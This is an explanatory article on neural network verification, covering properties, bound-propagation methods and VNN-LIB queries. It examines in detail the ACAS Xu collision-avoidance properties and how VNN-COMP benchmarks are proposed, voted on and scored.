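# Expert-designed specifications in neural network verification benchmarks: how they are used, how good they are and whether they match deployment

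## What is a specification, and how is it checked?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, not just on the inputs someone has tested. Its methods come from program verification, in which engineers prove facts about ordinary software. Its tools, called verifiers, take a network and an exact statement of what it must do. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), using sets of networks and statements called benchmarks. People either write the statements directly or choose the procedure that generates them.

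### Networks and properties

A trained neural network is a fixed function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. The inputs may be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the readings of a robot's sensors. The outputs are often scores, one for each kind of object or each available action. The function alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

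A programmer who has written a routine for factorials can prove that it computes factorials, because mathematics defines them. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nothing comparable is possible for a network that recognises cats, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat picture, and the lack of one is the reason for using a network at all. Verification therefore settles for partial requirements of the form

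for all x, if x satisfies P, then f(x) satisfies Q.

A property states that every input satisfying a precondition P produces an output satisfying a postcondition Q. P defines a region of inputs, and Q is a test on the output. A specification is the property or set of properties that a network has to satisfy, though usage varies. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for instance, defines a specification as a single pair of input and output conditions. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to disprove the property.

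Some requirements compare the network's outputs on more than one input. For example, if a network estimates house prices, adding floor space to a house should not lower the estimate. Most benchmark properties are simpler and involve only one input and its output.

Properties come from three sources, and the value of a proof depends a good deal on which one. An expert can write a property from knowledge of the application. For example, a robot with an obstacle on its right must not turn right, and a network that predicts the swing of a pendulum must not predict a gain in total energy, because that would violate physics. The oldest benchmark in the field consists of rules like these for aircraft collision avoidance. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases one of them, which forbids the advice "clear of conflict"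 when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Other properties come from a template, and the usual template is local robustness. Take an image x that belongs to class t, and choose a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the class with the highest score in f(x′) is t.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single coordinate, so the region is a box around x in which each pixel may shift by up to ε, independently of the others. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the box has 784 dimensions. When the outputs are quantities instead of classes, a variant of the definition requires the output to change by no more than some small δ. A script can generate thousands of these properties from a dataset, with no knowledge of the application beyond each image's label. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable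 Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification".

The third source is an algorithm that generates the property. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) start from the older hand-written programs that neural networks are replacing in video streaming and network traffic control. Their tool, SpecTRA, gathers recorded decisions of those programs, groups similar situations, draws a box around each group, and permits the network only the outputs that the older programs chose there. They built it because writing properties by hand is slow and, in their view, prone to error. A person still has to judge which older programs are worth imitating, just as a person picks ε.

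### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows what a verifier does with a property. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

The property is that y is at least −0.5 for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. These inputs form a square with infinitely many points, so checking them one by one is impossible.

Bound propagation sends the whole square through the network at once. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest values each quantity could take. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], which has no negative part for ReLU to cut off, so h₁ also lies in [0, 2]. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The smallest y these ranges allow is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0, so y lies in [−1, 2].

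That is correct but too loose to rule out y = −0.8, so the property remains open. Getting y = −1 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same input, but h₁ is 0 only at (0, 0) and h₂ is 1 only at (1, 0). Interval arithmetic misses this because it does not track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Albarghouthi gives a minimal example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

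The remedy is to split the problem. Suppose first that x₁ is at least x₂. Then x₁ − x₂ is not negative, ReLU leaves it alone, and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression for y can be negative on the square, so y is at least 0 everywhere and the property holds with a margin.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds on a region. If the bounds settle the question, it discards the region; otherwise, it splits the region and tries again on each part. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers that looked different were special cases of this procedure. The example above split on a ReLU, but a verifier can also split on the inputs. Cutting both inputs at 0.5 gives four smaller squares, where plain interval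 arithmetic gives lower bounds for y of −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, just enough to prove the property.

Tighter bounds can reduce the number of splits needed. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing h₂ with that line gives y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, whose lowest value on the square is −0.5. This is exactly the minimum the property requires, so the method proves the property without a split. It does so by carrying linear expressions through the network, whereas interval arithmetic carries only pairs of numbers. If the property had required y to be at least −0.25, this method would have failed and a split would have been necessary. Most of the engineering in modern verifiers concerns this trade-off between tighter bounds and more splits. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs the computation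 on graphics processors.

If the property instead requires y to be at most 1.5, the single point (1, 1) is enough to prove that the network violates it, because there h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 2.

Verifiers usually run a quick search for such points before they attempt a proof. They may sample at random, or follow the slope of the network's output towards a violation, as adversarial attacks on image classifiers do. In this example the violating inputs fill about 9 per cent of the square, so ten random samples would miss them all more than a third of the time. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the specification holds. As Bunel and colleagues put it, verification has to show that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

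### Complete methods and timeouts

Search alone can only refute properties, while bound propagation alone can only confirm them. Bound propagation is called incomplete because it confirms only those properties for which its bounds are tight enough. A complete method settles every property, given enough time. Branch and bound is the standard way to achieve completeness, but splitting does not guarantee it. *Fast and Complete* (2020) showed that a verifier can work through every possible split and still fail to settle a property unless its bounding step also checks feasibility, meaning whether any input satisfies the splits made so far. The small network above illustrates a related weakness. On the part where x₁ is at least x₂, interval arithmetic still gives −1 as the lower bound for y, even though no undecided ReLU remains to be split. The proof worked there because the algebra cancelled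 x₁, which interval arithmetic cannot do.

A complete verifier can take too long to be practical. The example had one ReLU whose input could take either sign, which gave two cases. With 50 such ReLUs there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in the worst case. Good bounds usually discard most of the combinations early. In practice, every task has a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property specification and a timeout, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. A complete verifier that runs out of time has not determined whether the property is true or has a counterexample.

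### Why "unsat" is the good answer

Verifiers descend from programs that solve systems of constraints, and such a program answers one kind of question: is there an assignment of values that meets all of these conditions? A property says something about all inputs, so it has to be turned round. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the two forms side by side. The property is "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". The query is "there exists an x such that P(x) and not Q(f(x))". The file that a verifier reads contains the query, and so it describes a counterexample. In VNN-LIB, the language that the competition uses for these files, the first property of the worked example comes down to five lines, with X for the inputs and Y for the output:

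```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] -0.5))
```

The last line describes the opposite of what the engineer wants. If no input meets all five conditions, the property holds and the verifier prints "unsat", for unsatisfiable. If some input does meet them, the property is violated, and the verifier prints "sat" and should supply that input. Newcomers often mix up the two results.

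The person who writes the file has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, and this becomes less trivial as the property grows. With ten classes, local robustness requires class t to score higher than each of the nine others. The negation requires at least one of them to score as high as t or higher, so every "and" becomes an "or".

A "sat" verdict is also easier for an outsider to check than an "unsat" verdict, because anyone can run the network once on the claimed counterexample. An "unsat" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so one has to either trust the verifier or demand a proof that another program can check. It is therefore important that a verifier be sound, meaning that it never reports that a violated property holds. Interval arithmetic is sound because its bounds, however loose, always contain every true output. If two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the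 organisers accept the "sat" answer only if the tool that gave it supplies a valid counterexample.

Soundness also depends on the arithmetic a verifier assumes. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas deployed networks compute with rounded ones, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, warn that proofs over the reals may fail for the network that actually runs. In the small network, for example, if x₂ is at least 0.000000001, then y is always greater than zero over the real numbers. But when the network runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.000000001, the sum and the difference both round to exactly 1, so y is exactly 0.

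### One run of the network, or many

All the properties so far are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of the network, with one input and one output. But many networks control something, such as a vehicle, so each output affects the next input. A closed-loop property concerns the network and the controlled system together over time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines such a system as safe if, over a fixed number of time steps, it reaches a goal set from every permitted starting state and never enters an unsafe set. To check this, a verifier needs a mathematical model of the vehicle as well as the network, and it must carry its bounds from each step to the next, so they can become looser along the way. Checking an open-loop property takes far less computation because it needs no model of the vehicle, but it doesn't show where a sequence of individually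 acceptable outputs will take the vehicle.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specification as written. In the worked example, y is proven to be at least −0.5 on the whole square, so further testing inside the square is unnecessary. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, just outside the square, y is −2. If a badly calibrated sensor can deliver a negative reading, the system may still produce an output below −0.5, even though the proof is valid. The proof also doesn't show that −0.5 was the right threshold. A mistake in the precondition can even make a property hold trivially. If the file requires x₁ to be both at least 1 and at most 0, no input qualifies, and a correct verifier will return "unsat" for any network.

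The verdict looks the same in each of these cases, and faster verifiers would not change that. The region should contain the inputs that the network will receive in operation, but Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most applications have no precise mathematical definition of those inputs. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, and lists how to come up with properties among the field's hardest and least discussed questions.

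## Where do the aircraft collision-avoidance properties come from?

The oldest expert-written specification that researchers still use to test verifiers is a set of ten properties for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) published the properties together with a verifier of the same name, and VNN-COMP 2026 still used all ten. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the verification tool Frama-C, calls the system a "de facto benchmark" and attributes this to its small number of inputs and their clear meaning. Anyone can picture two aircraft and ask whether a rule about them makes sense, which is hard to do with a rule that sets a range for each of 784 pixels.

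### A table compressed into 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which engineers developed after airliners had collided in mid-air. ACAS X is a newer design. Its developers described encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and had a computer work out the expected cost of each possible action in each situation, rather than writing the avoidance logic by hand. The result is a very large lookup table. ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft, and the networks replace the part that gives horizontal advice.

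The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the other one is the intruder. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- ρ, the distance between the two aircraft;
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's nose;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- the speeds of the ownship and of the intruder;
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
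- the advisory that the system gave last.

The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict", or COC, means no turn is needed. A weak left or weak right turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or strong right turn by 3 degrees per second. The table holds a cost for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest cost.

The ACAS-Xu lookup table has five parts, one for each previous advisory (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). Each part covers nearly 90 million situations, formed by combining 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 values of each angle and 12 of each speed.

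In 2017 the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that certified aircraft hardware could not hold it. They tried training a neural network to reproduce its scores, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues describe them as an early prototype.

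The other five quantities are the inputs to each network. According to MathWorks's documentation, distance ranges from 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), both angles from −π to π radians, the ownship's speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200 feet per second. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each turn these inputs into five scores, one per advisory. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, as in the table. Image classifiers select the highest score instead, and this difference has caused at least one mistake.

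### Ten rules from the builders

The properties come from people who knew the system unusually well. Five researchers at Stanford University wrote the 2017 paper. Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on compressing the table, and Kochenderfer had published on the design of ACAS X since 2011. In the paper, the researchers thank Neal Suchy of the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments.

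The paper gives three aims for the properties but does not trace them to a regulation or a requirements document. The system should not order unnecessary turns, its alerting regions should be uniform, with no inconsistent advice inside them, and strong turns should not appear when τ is high. The authors illustrate the concern about inconsistent advice with a map of a head-on encounter, coloured by the best advisory for each position of the intruder. The map shows clean regions, but they drew it from a finite set of samples, so a wrong advisory could lie between two of them. Earlier certification work had run such systems through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could also miss a wrong advisory.

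The table below gives the ten properties in plain words, with the networks Katz and colleagues wrote them for and the results they obtained. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network, and the third column gives that network's previous advisory and τ. The times cover only the runs that finished.

| No. | Rule | Networks in 2017 | Verdict in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for COC is at most 1,500 | all 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 h |
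| 2 | In the same situation, COC never has the highest score, so it is never the worst choice | 36, all with a turn as previous advisory | violated on 35, holds on 1 | 23 h |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, COC is not the best choice | 42 | holds on 42 | 8 h |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship, COC is not the best choice | 42 | holds on 42 | 3 h |
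| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is strong right | COC, 0 s | holds | 5 h |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is COC | COC, 0 s | holds | 50 h |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | COC, 100 s | timeout | – |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is COC or weak left | weak left, 100 s | violated | 11 h |
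| 9 | A nearby intruder produces the advice strong left, even if the last advice was weak right | weak right, 5 s | holds | 28 h |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is COC | strong left, 20 s | holds | 6 h |

Property 2 is easy to state backwards. *Reluplex* says that COC must not be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) says instead that COC must not be the best choice, and counts an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest score. This version treats the sensible advice, to carry on, as a failure.

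### One property in numbers

Each rule also has exact ranges, in an appendix to the 2017 paper. For property 3, "directly ahead" means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the ownship's nose. "Towards the ownship" means a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. With the limits of the input ranges filled in, the query in VNN-LIB looks like this:

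```
(assert (>= X[0] 1500.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1800.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.06))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))
(assert (<= X[2] 3.141592))
(assert (>= X[3] 980.0))
(assert (<= X[3] 1200.0))
(assert (>= X[4] 960.0))
(assert (<= X[4] 1200.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

The last four lines describe the counterexample, in which Y[0], the score for COC, is no higher than any other score. The competition's file contains different numbers because its copies of the networks need their inputs and outputs shifted and rescaled, as MathWorks points out.

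Some of the thresholds appear to have been chosen on a rescaled axis rather than in feet and seconds. Property 1 requires an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. Subtracting the midpoint of each speed's range and dividing by the range's width turns these into exactly 0.45 and −0.45. Rescaling would also explain the property's minimum distance of 55,947.691 feet, a figure that a pilot or regulator would be unlikely to choose. The paper gives no derivation for this distance or for the limit of 1,500 on the score.

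The ranges are also much narrower than the sentences that describe them. Property 10 is described as requiring COC when the intruder is far away, but it covers only intruders whose relative heading falls in a range 0.01 radians wide, or about 0.6 degrees. For properties 5 and 6 the range is half as wide. Property 3 covers only one side of the head-on direction. Relative headings run from −π to π, so an intruder flying almost straight at the ownship can have a heading near either end, but the property includes only those near the positive end. Property 6 has a distance range that is too wide, since it extends to 62,000 feet and the networks' defined inputs stop at 60,760.

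### From ten days to six hours

The runs that finished in 2017 add up to about ten days of computing. Property 1 alone took more than four and a half days, an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which Reluplex reached a verdict. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, a verifier that carries linear expressions through the network and splits the input ranges. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on a single eight-core machine without graphics processors, so better hardware cannot account for the gain. Within four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days.

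The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance, so that all 186 instances just fit within the six hours that a benchmark may take. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tool needed less than three seconds for many of the ACAS Xu instances. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* offers the whole set as a worked example for users of the company's commercial software.

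Later work has also resolved cases left open in 2017. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 "for all networks to which they apply". For property 1 that means all 45, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers warned that its results were therefore not guaranteed to be sound. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) found that a rounding bug had made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two safe networks.

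### Fifteen instances outside the original scope

The competition counts 186 instances because it runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which gives 180, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. The 2017 paper had 171 because it defined some properties for fewer networks. It defined property 2 only for the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and properties 3 and 4 for all networks except the three with COC as the previous advisory and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. The competition's 15 additional instances, nine for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4, therefore test a property on a network for which it was not originally written.

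*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) says that this follows later work by the original authors. That year's competition used the same 186 instances and time limit but did not score the instances. Ladner and colleagues repeat the explanation for 2026. Neither report mentions that the first version had exclusions.

The exclusions affect the verification results. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) examined the networks one region at a time, where a region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU stays either on or off, making the network linear there. It found networks that violate properties 3 and 4, in each case in the first region examined. Reluplex had proved both properties on 42 networks, so unless those proofs are wrong, the violations must be in the three networks that the 2017 paper left out.

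The paper gives no reason for leaving them out, but the geometry suggests one. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. If τ is 60 seconds, they will not lose vertical separation until about a minute after that. With no alert in progress, "clear of conflict" is then a reasonable advisory for the ownship, and a turn would be the kind of unnecessary advisory the authors wanted to rule out.

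A "violated" verdict on one of these three networks is still mathematically correct, because there is an input in the region for which the network gives COC the best score. Such an instance is as useful as any other for comparing verifiers. But it does not reveal a defect in the network, because the people who wrote the rule had exempted that network from it. Someone who judges the networks' safety by the number of violated instances would count these as faults.

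Geometry does not fully explain the exclusions. At a τ of 20 or 40 seconds, the aircraft also pass each other long before they lose vertical separation, yet the rule still applies to those networks, and the networks satisfy it. The lookup table probably explains why the cutoff falls between 40 and 60 seconds.

### Does the table obey the rules?

In 2026, Boniol and colleagues checked whether the table that the networks imitate also satisfies the properties, as one would expect. They converted each of the table's five parts into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that exactly reproduces the winning advisory for every entry. They wrote each property's precondition and the negation of its postcondition in the same form, then computed the overlap of all three. An empty overlap proves the property for that part of the table. Where the overlap was not empty, they confirmed the counterexamples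 by looking them up in the original table.

Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five parts, and property 8 holds on the only part to which it applies. Properties 1 and 2 fail on three parts, and properties 5 and 7 each fail on two. The authors conclude that some rules that Reluplex had verified on networks do not hold for the system those networks approximate. They ask whether the ground truth should be the table or operational rules that capture what people expect of it.

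The evidence that the properties conflict with the table is weaker than it first appears. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the decision diagrams store only the winning advisory, so neither property can be tested on the diagrams as written. The two properties' results are identical across all five parts of the table, which suggests that both were tested with the same stand-in condition. The 2017 paper stated properties 5 and 7 for a previous advisory of COC, and both hold on that part of the table and fail only on other parts. Each of properties 3 to 10 holds on the table for the previous advisories it was meant to cover in the 2017 paper.

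This fits what happened with property 8. Reluplex found a counterexample to it, and when Katz and colleagues compared the network's output with the table's, the two disagreed, so the error came from compressing the table into a network. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and they said that retraining would address it.

However, a "valid" result on the table may be based on very few entries. The table has 39 values for a full circle, so neighbouring angles are about 9 degrees apart on average, while the headings in property 5 span only 0.3 degrees. Boniol and colleagues also do not specify which values of τ they included when checking property 3, so it is unclear whether the three exempted networks follow the table.

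The same paper also compared the overall advice of five networks, one for each previous advisory, with the table's. The networks agree with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where it gives COC, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it advises a turn. Some of this gap may exist because the networks were trained on an earlier version of the table, since its five parts now total about 4.7 gigabytes and use ten values of τ where the networks use nine. A weak turn in place of a strong one presumably also counts as a disagreement. Even so, networks can satisfy most of the ten properties and still differ from the table in roughly a third of the situations where it advises a turn.

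### Later additions

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 15 properties, the original ten and five new ones, which later papers number 11 to 15. The new ones come from computer security researchers at Columbia University, not from the system's designers. They considered an attacker who flies the intruder and may choose any speed and angle within the stated ranges to provoke a wrong turn, and they therefore call all 15 "security properties". The new properties have the same mathematical form as the original ten, and ReluVal settled all 15. Some later papers on other tools report times for the full set, but the competition has used only the original ten.

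Researchers have also extracted properties from a trained network, instead of having experts write them for a verifier to test. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) took one of the 45 networks, recorded which of its ReLUs were on or off for many inputs, and used decision trees to find patterns that went with a particular advisory. It proved the resulting rules with Reluplex, and domain experts then judged them. Some of the rules were new to the experts, who accepted them as valid. A rule extracted this way can describe a mistake the network makes, so the method relies on the experts to catch it.

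Boniol and colleagues added a rule, which they also number 11. It requires the advice to be COC when the intruder is behind the ownship, flying in the same direction and no faster. The rule holds on all five parts of the table. Its precondition compares the two aircraft's speeds, so the input region is not a box, whereas all ten original properties use only fixed limits on each input.

The 2026 competition introduced two more benchmarks that build on these networks, isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu. Each has 50 instances with a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance, and both exist only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues list their sizes but had not yet received descriptions of them. Roy and colleagues explain that the older version of the format could constrain only one input and one output of one network, whereas a query in version 2.0 can contain several networks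 and declare one of them "isomorphic-to" another. The isomorphic_acasxu benchmark therefore probably compares pairs of networks that share a structure. It lists 50 networks, more than the 45 in the original family, so at least five must be new or altered copies. The monotonic_acasxu benchmark uses 31 networks and presumably requires that a score move in only one direction as some input grows. If so, both benchmarks check that two runs are consistent with each other, and neither specifies which advisory is right in a given encounter.

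Another 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, takes ACAS Xu instances, keeps their properties, and rewrites their networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. It does this because many older instances have become too easy to show differences between modern verifiers.

### Safety requirements or sanity checks?

Tool documentation often presents the ten rules as safety requirements, although the numbers do not support this for every rule. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, for example, describes rules such as property 3 as "critical for avoiding mid-air collisions".

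In property 3's region at equal altitude, the aircraft meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses the standard definition of a near mid-air collision, which is a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. By that definition, a near mid-air collision is already unavoidable in these encounters, whatever the network advises. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet at a τ of zero, so every encounter in its region already counts as a near mid-air collision. A turn might still prevent contact, but to keep the aircraft apart, the network had to advise a turn many seconds earlier, in situations that the property does not cover.

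Property 4 comes closer to a real safety requirement. The ownship is catching up with a slower intruder and would reach it in three to nine seconds. A strong turn begun at that point can move the ownship hundreds of feet sideways.

Several of the other rules address problems other than collisions. Properties 6, 7 and 10 limit false alarms, and property 8 prevents the advice from jumping from a weak left turn to something unrelated. A network that always answered COC would satisfy these four, and one that always answered "strong right" would satisfy properties 3, 4 and 5, but the full list excludes both. This is what one would expect from sanity checks, each of which tests whether the network gives the right answer in a situation where that answer is obvious.

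The 2017 paper's response to the two properties that failed supports this reading. It treats the violation of property 8 as a fault to be repaired, but accepts the violation of property 2, which failed on 35 of 36 networks. It explains that the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, so a network that has just ordered a turn may prefer another turn even when the intruder is far away. The verifier returned the same verdict for both properties, so the difference in response came from the designers' knowledge of how the system should behave. For property 8, the lookup table supplied that knowledge.

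None of the ten rules requires that the aircraft avoid colliding, which is the purpose of the system. All ten are open-loop properties, which cover one advisory at a time, but the system issues a new advisory every second during an encounter. When Bak and Tran analysed the networks and the aircraft together, they found encounters that end in a collision.

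## How do properties get into the competitions?

Katz and colleagues published the ACAS Xu properties three years before the first VNN-COMP, and the competition adopted them. Most of its other properties come from a yearly call for benchmarks, which anyone may answer. The proposer defines the properties, the competing teams vote on the benchmarks, and the organisers run the tools and count the points.

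SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two verifiers in the first competition, said that it was friendly, that the organisers did not rank the tools, and that the main aim was to standardise and share benchmarks. SAIL also contributed three of the networks, so some of the people who built verifiers supplied problems for them from the start. The organisers introduced common file formats in 2021 and two tracks in 2024, and they now publish a ranking. The main track, called regular, had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, while the extended track had 9 and then 6.

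### What a proposer has to supply

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), which went out in February, invited readers to enter a tool or propose a benchmark. New benchmarks were due by 8 May, and the vote was set for 29 May. The 2025 VNN-COMP website describes proposers as people who have networks and properties they would like to check, and who can share both publicly. A company that cannot release the network it uses therefore cannot propose it.

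For 2026, VNN-COMP asked proposers for networks in the ONNX format, specifications in VNN-LIB, and a way to generate the instances from a random seed. A new seed produces different instances, such as another hundred test images, so teams cannot tune their tools to the exact instances of the final run. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, teams had to finalize their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public.

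Random seeds work well for properties that come from a template. A script can create a new property by centring a box on a different image, but it cannot write a new aircraft rule to add to the ten ACAS Xu properties. Those ten are the same every year, so a team can prepare for all 186 instances in advance. When proposers combine a rule with a seed, they usually keep the rule fixed and randomise the inputs it applies to.

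The other constraint is that the time limits of all instances in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. A proposer can divide this into six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. The proposers of safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, allowed 20 seconds per instance and drew 1,080 instances at random, which comes to exactly six hours. The traffic-sign benchmark allows 480 seconds per instance and so has room for only 45. These cover three networks, three images per network and five sizes of perturbation, so the benchmark tests at most nine different images. The organisers do not seem to enforce the six-hour limit strictly. In the statistics that Ladner and colleagues give for 2026, the time limits for linearizenn add up to 15 hours and those for ml4acopf to 11.5.

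### Who proposes and who votes

At least 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came from people who also entered a tool that year. The α,β-CROWN team, which won the competition, proposed seven of them, one with researchers at Northeastern University. These seven contain 1,006 of the track's 3,373 instances.

This does not show that the benchmarks favour the winner. For several of them, the team removed every instance that a basic version of its own method could already verify, which if anything makes them harder for α,β-CROWN. But a team that proposes a benchmark knows its networks long before its rivals do, and it naturally proposes the kinds of network it studies.

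The tool teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. Proposers who have not entered a tool do not vote. In 2025 each team had one vote. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 every benchmark received at least one vote, so the organisers scored all of them.

Seven benchmarks moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026: ml4acopf, ViT, LSNC-ReLU, VGGNet16, traffic signs, Yolo and Relusplitter. An overview table in the 2026 report still lists them as extended, but the report's statistics and results place them in the regular track.

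The vote appears to depend largely on what the tools can process. All 24 regular benchmarks exist in both versions of VNN-LIB, while four of the six extended ones exist only in the new version. Only six tools scored any points on the extended benchmarks, but these benchmarks are not harder for tools that can read them, since α,β-CROWN decided all 245 of their instances.

The published rules never require anyone to judge whether a property matters in its application. Proposers, teams and organisers could raise this question when they discuss the benchmarks on GitHub before the vote, and a team can vote for a benchmark because it finds it important.

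The closest thing to a review is an optional paper of four to six pages, which researchers on a programme committee assess. VNN-COMP's guidelines suggest that proposers use the introduction to describe the "problem domain, real-world relevance, or verification challenge", and that they discuss the benchmark's difficulty and relevance. Because the guidelines say "or", the introduction can cover only the difficulty.

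### How a verdict becomes a score

A correct verdict, whether "holds" or "violated", earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150 points, and a timeout earns nothing. Since 2025 the organisers have given no bonus for speed.

The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the points of the highest-scoring tool and multiply by 100. A tool with a negative total gets zero. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, however many instances it contains. In the regular track, the smallest benchmark, cersyve, has 12 instances and safeNLP has 1,080, so one cersyve instance can be worth 90 times as much as one safeNLP instance.

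A correct answer gains 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool raises its expected score by giving an answer it has not proved only if that answer is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. On safeNLP, the verifier nnenum decided 841 instances correctly and gave 54 incorrect results, so it scored 310 points out of a possible 10,800.

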